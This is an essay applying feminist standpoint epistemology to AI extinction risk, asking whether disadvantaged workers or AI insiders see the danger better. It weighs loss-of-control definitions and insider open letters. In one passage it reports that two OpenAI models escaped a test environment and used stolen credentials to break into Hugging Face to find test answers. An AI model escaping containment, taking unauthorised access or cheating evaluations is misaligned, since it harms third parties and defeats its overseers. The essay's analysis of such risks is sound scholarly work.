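# Epistemic privilege and risks that threaten everyone

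## What epistemic privilege is, and what makes a risk universal

Epistemic privilege, often called epistemic advantage, means being better placed than other people to know about some subject. The idea belongs mainly to standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed from the 1970s onward to explain how people with little power can come to understand parts of their society better than the people who run it. Most of the theory's examples concern injustices that affect only some groups. The theory is harder to apply to a danger that threatens all of humanity. Suppose AI could kill everyone. A content moderator in Nairobi sorts violent and abusive material for an AI company, and an engineer in San Francisco trains the company's models. Is either of them better placed to understand that danger than the other, or than anyone else?

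One reply, the universality argument, is that no social position gives better insight into a danger that threatens everyone equally. But standpoint theorists claim less than this reply tends to assume, and fewer dangers threaten everyone than the phrase "existential risk" might suggest.

### From situated knowledge to a standpoint

Standpoint theory starts from the thesis of situated knowledge, which holds that what people know, and how they know it, depends partly on their social position, meaning their place in relations of class, gender, race, nationality, occupation and power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives an example from Terri Elliot. One person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another, in a wheelchair, sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. Neither is mistaken, but the wheelchair user has learned something about the building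 that the other visitor had no reason to notice. The thesis has limits. Elizabeth Anderson writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* that feminist philosophers do not think gender affects whether someone knows that two and two make four, or that water quenches thirst.

Alison Wylie's *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (2012) builds standpoint theory from three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that nobody has a "view from nowhere", because history and circumstance affect what anyone knows. The second is that hierarchies of power account for much of this effect, since they help decide what work people do, whom they depend on and what they must understand to get by. The strongest, which Wylie calls the inversion thesis, is that people at the margins of such a hierarchy sometimes know more than people at its centre. The inversion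 thesis needs its own argument, because one can accept that position shapes knowledge and still doubt that a low position improves it.

Briana Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (2023) explains epistemic privilege by asking what makes one person more likely than another to be right. Toole starts with two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. If they are equally good at sums and have both read the bill, neither is better placed to get the answer right. If one of them never looked at the bill, or has drunk too much wine, the other is better placed. The advantage can come from having more evidence or from being more competent with the same evidence, and Toole argues that a subordinate position can supply either. People who regularly meet sexism have more instances of it to reason from. They may also have had to learn how the powerful see things. The Internet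 Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of the Māori, who had to learn English under colonial rule while the colonisers could manage without learning Māori.

In the technical sense, a standpoint is a critical understanding that a group works out from its social position. Occupying the position does not automatically supply it, and Wylie quotes Kathi Weeks's formula that a standpoint is "achieved, not given". For example, before activists named sexual harassment, many women who had suffered it thought their experience was peculiar to them, and they found the pattern only by comparing accounts. Feminists call this kind of collective work consciousness-raising, and Toole likens it to medical training. A doctor and a patient can read the same file listing anxiety, a raised heart rate and a flushed face, and the doctor will infer high blood pressure while the patient thinks of panic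 attacks. Outsiders who take part in consciousness-raising can therefore come to share the group's standpoint, and members who never do so will lack it. Toole uses "advantage" for what a position supplies and "privilege" for what a standpoint supplies, a distinction that other writers often blur.

Wylie rejects any "automatic and comprehensive epistemic privilege" as untenable. Critics have repeatedly taken standpoint theorists to believe that oppressed people know better by default and about everything, but Wylie finds it hard to name one who ever defended the automatic kind. Nine years earlier, in *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) had already listed the rejection of automatic privilege among the few points on which everyone in a contentious debate agreed. Uma Narayan, whom Wylie cites, observed that oppression can also deny people the education they would need to theorise their own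 situation. So nobody in this literature would infer from the moderator's place in the hierarchy alone that she understands human extinction better than the engineer does, and refuting that inference is not enough to refute standpoint theory.

The remaining question is scope, the range of subjects a claim of epistemic privilege covers. Natalie Ashton, in *Relativising Epistemic Advantage*, notes that standpoint theorists usually expect to argue for such privilege one domain at a time, and that they find it most easily where the subject is social relations. Physics seems to be out of reach. Wylie quotes a critic of sexism in the physical sciences who remarked that "photons have no gender", and responds with a case from archaeology. Joan Gero had examined research on the Paleoindians, early inhabitants of the Americas whom archaeologists pictured as specialised hunters of mammoth and bison.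 Men in the field concentrated on hunting weapons, while women worked mainly on simpler stone tools, which yielded evidence of much more varied foraging. Other researchers cited the women less than the men unless the women published with a male co-author. The women's evidence went largely unnoticed, and the field kept asking what had happened to the big-game hunters once the big game died out.

Wylie concedes that gender was part of the subject matter there, but argues that the same pattern of neglect could skew a field whose subject has nothing to do with gender. That seems right, though it only concerns whose findings a field takes up. Wylie does not make the stronger claim that women are better at observing photons.

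### Anderson's seven requirements

If privilege is local, anyone who claims it must specify what they are claiming. Anderson lists seven things that a complete standpoint theory must state, and gives the car mechanic as an example of a limited claim that few people dispute. The comparison below applies the list to the mechanic's claim and to the classic Marxist claim on behalf of workers.

| What the theory must specify | The car mechanic | Workers under capitalism |
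|---|---|---|
| The social position | People who repair cars for a living | The working class |
| The scope | What is wrong with a car | How capitalism works, and basic questions of social science and history |
| The feature of the position that produces the privilege | The mechanic's role | Oppression, a central place in production, productive labour |
| The ground that justifies the claim | Practical experience of repairs | An interest in the truth about whom capitalism serves, and direct experience of its basic relations |
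| The kind of superiority | Greater reliability | A grasp of underlying regularities, and of the fact that people can change them |
| The perspectives it surpasses | Those of car owners | Those of capitalists |
| The way in | Training and practice | Collective consciousness of the workers' role; holding the job is not enough |

The mechanic's claim is easy to accept because experience with repairs explains why mechanics are more often right, and because we can test it without relying on their opinion, by seeing whether the car starts. The claim is also narrow, since a mechanic knows no better than a car owner whether a city should have fewer cars.

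The workers' claim to epistemic privilege goes back to Hegel's account of the master and the slave, from which later writers drew the idea that oppression is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx, and later György Lukács, applied this idea to the working class. On this account, workers need to know whose interests capitalism serves, while owners can ignore the question. Workers are at the centre of production, so they experience its basic transaction, the sale of labour for a wage, first-hand. Because they make goods, they think about how goods are used, while owners think about what goods can be exchanged for. Once workers recognise their common predicament and act on it, their actions help make their understanding true, much as people know what they are doing because they are the ones doing it.

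These grounds are weaker than the mechanic's. Anderson reports Helen Longino's objection that standpoint theorists cannot decide which standpoints have privilege without circular reasoning. The circularity can arise in the workers' case because someone who doubts Marx's account of capitalism will also doubt that workers are specially placed to confirm it. Most standpoint theorists have since moved to more modest, contingent claims. Many of these concern "insider-outsiders", people from subordinate groups who need an accurate picture of the privileged world to navigate it.

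In the classic version of epistemic privilege, Marxists held that workers see the social world in relation to universal human interests, while owners see it only in relation to the interests of their class. This still bears directly on shared dangers because, on this view, a stake common to all of humanity does not give everyone equal insight.

The engineer in San Francisco seems similar to the mechanic, because her claim would rest on her job and her experience of how models behave. The moderator's claim would be closer to the workers', because she could say that she sees what the company asks of the people it depends on, and things its managers don't need to look at. Each would then have to show that her knowledge extends to human extinction, which is a large further step for both.

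### Which catastrophes are universal

Human extinction means that every human being dies. Philosophers commonly use "existential catastrophe" to mean either extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been, though they dispute how to draw that line. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. U.S. law uses somewhat different definitions, which Congress enacted in December 2022. In Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security), "existential risk" covers only human extinction, while "global catastrophic risk" covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale, with no threshold of deaths.

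Loss of control is a different sort of category because it describes who is in charge without specifying the harm. It is a state in which humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems that shape their lives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. AI systems might cause this by actively undermining oversight, or people might cede control passively by relying on AI for more and more decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover.

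These definitions don't require that anyone die. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts take seriously the possibility that losing control could lead to extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. Even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes outcomes ranging from dystopian futures to the complete marginalization of humanity.

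*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Apollo Research, gives the finest gradation of loss of control. It places twelve scenarios from the literature on scales of severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop), and derives three degrees from them. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, though this may take great effort and resources. Humanity dies out only in the "strict" degree, which is permanent and maximally severe. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain to place. They also quote a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that counts an AI system's deviation from its designers' rules as loss of control, which could include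 an episode confined to a single company.

Of these outcomes, only extinction is universal by definition. A global catastrophe kills some people and leaves others alive. An existential catastrophe short of extinction leaves people in a lasting condition that may be much worse for some than for others. For example, a permanent dictatorship would be worse for its subjects than for the dictator. Loss of control is universal in one respect, since the outcome is "outside anyone's control", but the definition doesn't specify the harm or how much control each person had to lose. Any of these other outcomes might affect everyone equally, but that is a factual claim that needs evidence. Even for extinction, the definition covers only the end state, not who dies first, who suffers beforehand or who caused it.

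The universality argument is therefore strongest for extinction, where it puts three items on Anderson's list in doubt. The first is the social position, which has to differ from others in some relevant way, because everyone seems to be in the same position when faced with extinction. The second is the scope of the privilege, because standpoint theorists have had their successes on subjects like wages and harassment, and the death of every human being looks more like a matter for physics or engineering. The third is the feature of the position that produces the privilege. A wheelchair user knows about the stairs because they stop her but not others, whereas extinction would kill everyone, and no one alive has been through it.

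This last doubt applies only to epistemic privilege that comes from being more exposed to a risk than others are. A mechanic on a bus with failing brakes is in the same danger as the other passengers but still knows more about the brakes. Where exposure is equal, a defender of the engineer or the moderator has to point to something else about her position, such as the work she does, the evidence she receives, or what she has had to learn about the people in charge.

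## The case that extinction gives no social position a better view

The universality argument holds that no social position gives a better view of extinction risk from AI, because the risk threatens everyone. The premise and the conclusion usually come from different people. The premise comes from writers who think AI will probably kill everyone, while the conclusion appears mostly in short replies to activists who want the AI safety field to pay more attention to disadvantaged groups.

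### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In March 2023 he wrote in TIME that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like the conditions of the time, was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The AI in this forecast is indifferent to people rather than hostile, and it uses their atoms for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply the forecast to any group anywhere on the planet that builds such a system with techniques like today's, and they say they do not mean it as hyperbole. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that the book's title expresses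 what they think is by far the most likely outcome, not complete certainty.

On this view, wealth and rank protect nobody. Yudkowsky writes that "we all live or die as one" and calls this a fact of nature. But Yudkowsky is urging governments to stop treating AI as a contest between nations, not discussing who knows what. Other people have applied the same premise to poverty, pointing out that no story about misaligned AI has the system harming only poor or vulnerable people. That is true of the extinction stories, but it proves less than it seems to, since a flood that drowns a whole town may still reach the cheap houses by the river first.

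The conclusion about whom to listen to came up in an exchange in spring 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains why a small and insular field might need a mass movement behind it. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, cites a common refrain among community organisers, "center the most impacted". The article's examples of people who feel the effects of AI most directly today include content moderators in Nairobi, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and first-generation graduates struggling in the job market. One reader replied that the slogan makes no sense as a response to extinction, "which maximally impacts everyone". The reader said the same of unemployment, arguing that AI is coming for everyone's job regardless of race or sex.

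The reader is right if the slogan is taken literally. If a danger would do everyone the greatest possible harm, then "the most impacted" are everyone, and there is no one in particular to centre. But McCoy's reason for centring the most impacted was that they will "fight the hardest", not that they know more. A universal danger doesn't refute that, because people whom AI has already hurt may be readier to march than people who only expect it to hurt them. Akshyae Singh, who is quoted in the same article, comes closer to a claim about knowledge. Singh grew up in India and co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety. He doubts that a field in which brown people have no voice could produce a solution that benefits him, and asks how its members would know how he feels. His claim is about what a remedy would do for people, which the reader's reply doesn't address.

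The argument is also weaker for unemployment than for extinction. Death leaves everyone with nothing, whereas people who lose their jobs keep any savings, land or company shares they had.

### The argument in four steps

Nobody in the exchange spelled the argument out, but it seems to run like this:

1. A social position gives epistemic privilege about a subject only if people in that position stand in a special relation to the subject, which people elsewhere do not share.
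2. If AI causes human extinction, it kills everyone, whatever their social position.
3. So everyone stands in the same relation to human extinction by AI.
4. So no social position gives epistemic privilege about human extinction by AI.

Standpoint theorists can accept the opening premise, because Anderson's list already requires them to name the feature of a position that produces its privilege, and a feature that everyone had could not do that. The premise that extinction kills everyone is true by definition. It is also conditional, so even someone who finds the scenario absurd can accept it. The inference from "everyone would die" to "everyone stands in the same relation" is doubtful, though three separate reasons make it attractive.

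One argument is that everyone has an equal stake in avoiding extinction. Marxists credited workers with a better view of capitalism partly because owners gain from not seeing whom it serves. When an arrangement benefits one group and harms another, outsiders have some reason to prefer the harmed group's account. But nobody benefits from extinction. The chief executive's children would die along with the moderator's, so both parents have the same interest in the truth and neither seems to have a motive for ignoring it. Yudkowsky relies on something like this when he hopes that policymakers will act once they realise that their own children would die too.

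This reason applies to extinction itself but not to the activity that risks it. Nobody gains from extinction, but a company may gain a great deal from building AI that has some chance of causing it, and those gains come first. Suppose that if AI goes well, a founder expects to make a billion dollars and a moderator expects to earn a couple of dollars an hour, and that both expect to die if it goes badly. The founder then has a larger stake in believing that extinction is unlikely, even though both would lose their lives.

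Some critics have used equal stakes against the AI safety field. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the charge that elites worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would reach them, since other harms would reach everyone else first. If that is right, people with an equal stake in extinction can still give it unequal attention, because some of them have more pressing things to fear. The charge would explain why elites think about extinction, but it gives no reason to believe they are wrong about it.

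A second reason is that nobody has experienced human extinction, and nobody would survive to describe it. Nobody had experienced a nuclear attack before August 1945 either, but Hiroshima had survivors, and other people could learn from them. Women discovered the pattern of sexual harassment by comparing accounts. Extinction would leave no accounts to compare, so the kind of evidence on which standpoint theorists most often rely is missing now and will stay missing. Yudkowsky draws a similar lesson for engineering. In most fields people can learn from a failure and try again, but they could not do so after a failure that killed everyone.

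But if a lack of direct experience made everyone equally able to judge the danger, AI researchers would have no advantage either, and nobody's estimate would be better than a guess. Yudkowsky, who has worked on the subject for twenty years, could hardly accept that. People usually judge unprecedented events by looking at their parts. Geologists, for example, can say a good deal about what a large asteroid would do without having lived through an impact.

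Small versions of some parts of the AI story have already happened. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of the company's models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face's engineers are not socially disadvantaged, but being the target of the attack gave them evidence that the models' builders lacked.

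Experiencing the incident also seems to have changed minds at OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and later said that the world might have to pace AI development. Altman had presumably known for years that such a breach was possible. There is a separate dispute over whether experiencing conquest or colonisation can also count as experiencing part of an extinction.

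The hardest reason to answer concerns scope. Whether AI would kill everyone depends on how AI systems behave, and people can know a great deal about oppression without knowing about that behavior. Yudkowsky writes that the danger is intrinsic to powerful systems that "optimize hard", meaning that they search very effectively for whatever actions best meet some criterion. If the criterion leaves out human survival and the system is capable enough, it may find actions that meet the criterion and kill people. This would be as true in an equal society as in an unequal one. Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype of AI debates in which the "alignment" camp regards the problem as technical and the "ethics" camp regards the roots of AI's harms as social. If the alignment camp is right, a content moderator's position gives her no special insight into whether AI would cause extinction.

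Yet the behaviour of AI systems is only part of what decides whether they kill everyone. Somebody also has to build the dangerous system before anyone knows how to make it safe, and everybody who could have stopped them has to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, since they base their forecast on the "institutional conduct" around AI as well as on technical knowledge. If we ignore other routes to extinction, we can write the chance of extinction from AI as a product:

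P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction, if built)

Suppose two people agree that a superhuman AI built before anyone knows how to control it would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. One of them trusts companies and governments to hold back and puts the chance that someone builds one at 20%, which makes the overall risk 10%. The other puts that chance at 80%, which makes the risk 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree completely about how AI works can give estimates of extinction risk that differ fourfold, because they disagree about how companies and governments behave. Standpoint theorists have had their successes on subjects like how powerful institutions behave.

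### Four relations to one danger

The deeper problem is the word "relation", which can mean at least four different things.

Everyone on an ocean liner with no lifeboats would drown if it sank, from the owner to the men who shovel the coal. But if the hull cracked below the waterline and only the engine crew could see the crack, they would be better placed than the others to know whether the ship was sinking. If the universality argument were sound, nobody on board would be better placed than anyone else to know this, which is obviously false.

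| Relation to the danger | On the ship | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the outcome | Everyone drowns | Everyone dies |
| Exposure on the way | Water reaches the lowest cabins first | Some people may lose work or security long before the end |
| Part in causing it | The owner put off repairs to save money | A few companies train the most capable systems |
| Access to evidence | The engine crew can see the crack and watch the water rise | Company staff can study unreleased models and see where safety measures fail |

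Only the stake is equal for everyone by definition. Each of the other relations to the risk can give people knowledge that others lack. On a leaking ship, the passengers in the lowest cabins know that water is coming in because their feet are wet. The owner knows about the repairs and has a reason to keep quiet. The engine crew know how fast the water is rising and whether the pumps can cope.

Defenders of the argument would need to show either that the four relations always occur together or that only the stake matters for knowledge. The ship example rules out the first. The second seems backwards, because a stake in the outcome is the poorest source of knowledge of the four. A passenger desperate to know whether the ship is sinking has an excellent reason to check the hull, but she can't learn its condition from her desperation alone.

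A defender of the argument might reply that an engine crew is just an occupation, while standpoint theory is about oppression. That is wrong about standpoint theory, whose classic case concerns what people learn from their place in production. The reply has a point, though. The men who shovel the coal have the lowest rank on the ship, but they see the crack because of where they work, and a captain who slept next to the boilers would see it too. Their rank matters only indirectly, because it explains why they are down there and the captain isn't. If a better view comes entirely from access to evidence, then anyone with that access has it, and in AI those people are mostly well paid.

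### What AI company employees can see

The staff of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are the closest equivalent to an engine crew. Some of them described what they know in two open letters, one from 2024 and one from 2026.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how great the risks of different harms were. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI.

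Outsiders could once check more of this for themselves. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, less than a decade ago anyone with a handful of graphics processors could train a language model, so a university lab could in theory have made OpenAI's breakthroughs. Now companies build the leading models in private and do more and more of the safety research too.

The signers also explained why the public might not hear what insiders know. AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that Kokotajlo, one of the signers, risked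 losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company who signed by name.

When speaking openly can cost that much, we can't infer much from silence. An employee who says nothing may think there is nothing to worry about, or may need the money. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he had estimated the danger correctly, since people sometimes give up a lot of money for mistaken beliefs.

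The 2026 letter had far more signers. Employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, and Nolan reports that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The newsletter writer thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

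Seventy of the signers added public comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied into *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, along with the list of names. Some describe things that would be hard to see from outside. Matthew Rahtz had spent three years on evaluations of AI capabilities and still found the recent pace of progress a shock. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, had seen how the pace pressures companies to cut corners on safety. These comments are as much about the signers' working conditions as about AI itself.

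But the same people disagree about how serious the danger is. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to pace AI without proper care could do more harm than good. The statement never mentions extinction, and thezvi thinks its writers kept it vague on purpose so that people with different views of the danger could sign. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders think automated AI research might get out of control, but much weaker evidence about whether everyone will die.

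Working for an AI company also doesn't guarantee access to the evidence. A recruiter, an account executive and a content producer signed the statement alongside the chief scientists. Thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. Those who hadn't signed weren't necessarily dissenters, because the statement was only a few hours old and many of them may not have heard of it.

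This time signing was less risky, because both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. An employer's endorsement also raises the suspicion that the warning serves the company. Three years earlier, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) had warned against industry leaders who want to profit from "bringing the people fire" and also to be "trusted as the firefighters", and whose proposals for regulation would cement their own power. *AI and the falling sky*, a peer-reviewed paper, points to the conflicts of interest that arise when technology leaders take charge of public debates about ethics. In September 2026, the New York state legislator Alex Bores said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, as reported in Axios' *Labs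 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Warning about AI can make a company look powerful and help it shape the rules, but it can also lead to costly audits and pauses. Outsiders therefore can't correct for these incentives by simply adding ten points to every insider's estimate or subtracting ten. Nate Soares thinks the 2026 statement plays down the danger. Soares objects that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or very likely to collapse would not begin a joint statement by saying how much the bridge could improve people's commutes. The critics of 2023 thought the industry's warnings exaggerated the danger. Both sides can point to commercial interests to support their view.

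Insiders are easier to believe when what they say is bad for them or their employer. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic to avoid contributing to a race towards systems that people might be unable to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His admission about the plan deserves a lot of weight, because he is very well placed to know and his employer has little to gain from it. His 10% estimate deserves less, because it depends on what rival companies and governments will do, which he can't see from inside Anthropic.

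Axios credited insiders with "the clearest view" of AI's progress, but also with the strongest motives to keep racing. If both are true, outsiders may sometimes judge better than insiders, even with less evidence. Yudkowsky thought so in 2023. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might cause extinction, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. The anecdote doesn't prove much, since Yudkowsky already agreed with the outsiders. But he is the best-known defender of the universality argument's premise, and his belief that people's place in the industry affects how well they judge the danger is awkward for that argument.

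William Saunders, another signer of the 2024 letter, drew a different conclusion from a danger to everyone. Saunders (2024) told the US Senate that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions about advanced AI by themselves. When an organisation builds technology that imposes significant risks on everyone, he said, the public and scientists must be involved in deciding what to do about those risks. He also wanted the companies to share the results of their safety tests. On this view, a danger to everyone gives everyone a claim to take part in the decision, and the companies have to share their evidence because not everyone has it.

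### What disadvantage can and cannot show

The argument that no social position gives a better view of extinction, because extinction would kill everyone, fails as its proponents state it. People would not all have the same evidence beforehand, and those in some occupations are better placed to know about the danger.

A narrower claim may still be true, that social disadvantage in particular gives no insight into the technical question of whether an AI system trained in a given way would turn against people and be able to defeat them. The moderator in Nairobi may know a good deal about how AI companies treat their workers, but that doesn't tell her whether a future model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards. She could find out more by studying models, but so could the engineer, who already has them. It is hard to see how being poor or exploited would give her either of Toole's two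 advantages here, more evidence or more competence with it.

Some people who make the universality argument also appeal to the historical record. They say that if disadvantage gave people insight into the danger of extinction, disadvantaged groups should have been among the first to raise the alarm. Instead, a small community raised it. Bristow and colleagues report that its critics describe it as predominantly highly educated white men from fairly affluent backgrounds. This is only weak evidence, because raising an alarm takes time, money and an audience, which poor people tend to lack whatever they know. The record also counts in the community's favour only if the alarm was justified, which is the question at issue.

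The narrower claim doesn't depend on the risk threatening everyone. Suppose a faulty AI system could kill only the inhabitants of one poor city. Whether the system has the fault would still be a technical question, and the disadvantage of living in that city would not help anyone answer it.

The claim therefore covers only how a system would behave once built, not whether a company would build it anyway, what the company would tell the public, or whose warnings its managers would ignore. Even the technical question is not completely separate from these matters, because a tester who finds a dangerous flaw still has to get someone to listen.

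## The case that people already harmed see more

Two arguments support the view that people whom society has already harmed understand even a universal danger better than others do. The first is that extinction from AI would happen because some people built a dangerous system and others failed to stop them, and anyone who has been harmed by such arrangements has had reason to learn how they work. The second is that for some peoples, the world their ancestors knew has already ended, and they remember how it happened.

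Neither argument requires special insight into how AI systems behave. Both are about companies, governments and the people who live under them.

### Dangers that people produce

Part of the risk from AI comes from companies that compete, ignore warnings that would be expensive to act on, and are not accountable to anyone outside. People with little power encounter the same behavior in smaller matters. They have more reason to study it than the managers do, because the mistakes harm them.

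Suppose the company employing the moderator in Nairobi promises its moderators counselling, then cancels it when a rival undercuts its prices. She complains and nobody answers. She now knows something about how the company treats promises that become expensive and complaints from people it can easily replace. The engineer in San Francisco may never find this out, because the company keeps its promises to her for fear of losing her to a competitor.

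Climate activists already argue in a similar way. *The End of the World, for Whom?* blames the present danger on decisions by "a few white men from a few white nations", and contrasts these men with families who grew up in worlds those decisions had shattered. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, defends oppressed people's visions of the end of the world, partly because such visions can clarify those people's own political situation. This claim is about understanding society, so it could be true even of a vision that gets the cause or date of the catastrophe wrong.

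Some invented numbers show how far the moderator's evidence goes. Suppose that half of all AI companies are reliable and half are unreliable. A reliable company breaks a costly promise to its moderators 20% of the time, and an unreliable one does so 60% of the time. Once we learn that this company broke its promise, the chance that it is unreliable rises from 50% to 75%:

P(unreliable | broken promise) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

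But the 75% is about how the company treats its moderators. Managers lose little by cheating moderators, but they would die along with everyone else if their carelessness led to extinction. If the company's reliability in treating moderators had nothing to do with its reliability in preventing extinction, the cancelled counselling would be no evidence about its safety testing.

A company's treatment of its moderators is probably related to its approach to safety. A company that cancels counselling because a rival is cheaper will feel the same pressure to cut its safety tests short when the rival is about to release a better model. Managers who never answer workers' complaints may not hear about a failed test either. So the moderator's evidence should make us more worried about the company's approach to safety, though less than the calculation suggests.

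Having been harmed can also mislead a person. Someone cheated by a company has a reason to find out how it works, but she also has a reason to think the worst of it, and may look much harder for promises it broke than for promises it kept.

### Whether oppression itself is needed

Lidal Dror's *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?* asks where the advantage of oppressed people comes from and whether others could have it too. Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, describes Dror's main thought experiment. Jane is a white expert on the Black civil rights movement who knows every fact, including every moral fact, about the oppression of Black people in the United States. She has never experienced that oppression, so she doesn't know what it feels like. Dror finds it implausible that she must therefore understand less about how racism works.

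Most claims about oppression are about how people treat one another, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Dror therefore thinks outsiders can learn to justify such claims, to spot subtle forms of oppression and to recognise it in new settings. He makes an exception for claims that are true because of how someone feels, such as the claim that a particular remark hurt, where the person who felt the hurt has an advantage that nobody else can acquire.

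Oppressed people therefore tend to know more about oppression, though not always, and other people can know about it too. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists three sources of this tendency: more informative experiences, stronger incentives to learn, and networks of other people who know a lot. Social position is only a proxy for these. If all we know about two people is that one belongs to an oppressed group, we should ask that person about oppression. If we also know what each of them has been through, we should rely mostly on that instead.

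We can check whether each source applies to the danger from AI. The moderator has seen an organisation ignore a warning, which is useful experience, but so has a well-paid safety tester whose managers shelved her report. The moderator's incentives are mixed, because she lacks a founder's financial reasons for believing that all is well but her job depends on the company's contract. A retired teacher with neither shares nor a contract has less reason to ignore the danger than either the moderator or the founder.

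Networks may matter most. A moderator who has seen one broken promise can't tell how common they are, but moderators who compare notes across ten companies can find out how often companies break promises and which ones do it most. The calculation above relied on made-up figures of this kind. Standpoint theorists mean something close to this when they say that a group has to achieve its standpoint together. But safety testers at ten companies could also compare notes if their contracts allowed it.

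So the argument from causes doesn't depend on oppression itself. Oppression makes the relevant experiences more common and removes some of the reasons for ignoring them, but people can have those experiences without being oppressed, and can be oppressed without learning much. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes the second point in the title of a 2022 Jacobin interview, "Oppression Is Not a Prep School". He objects to the norm that privileged people should automatically defer to marginalised people, which he thinks destroys solidarity. If a government wanted a panel to judge whether AI companies will keep their safety commitments, it should choose members for what they have seen companies do, a standard some moderators would meet but many would not.

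If the engineer can learn what the moderator knows about their employer, she can't use her salary as an excuse for not knowing it. In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) argues against the idea that people in dominant positions face limits on what they can know about oppression, however hard they try. Tilton calls this idea an "excuse for ignorance and silence". Some standpoint theorists have encouraged it by treating a marginalised position as necessary for a standpoint.

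Tilton collects several advantages from the literature. The most useful one for a new kind of danger is probably that people at the margins sometimes consider hypotheses that others overlook. A manager may ask only whether a safety policy is good enough, while someone who has watched the company drop other policies will also ask what would make it drop this one. Once she has raised that question, though, anyone else can ask it too.

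### Peoples whose world has already ended

The argument from precedent starts from particular histories. In 2018 the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, objected to stories that present climate change as a coming fall from stability into crisis. Colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through the hardships that many non-Indigenous people dread most: ecosystem collapse, the loss of species, economic crash, forced relocation and the disintegration of cultures.

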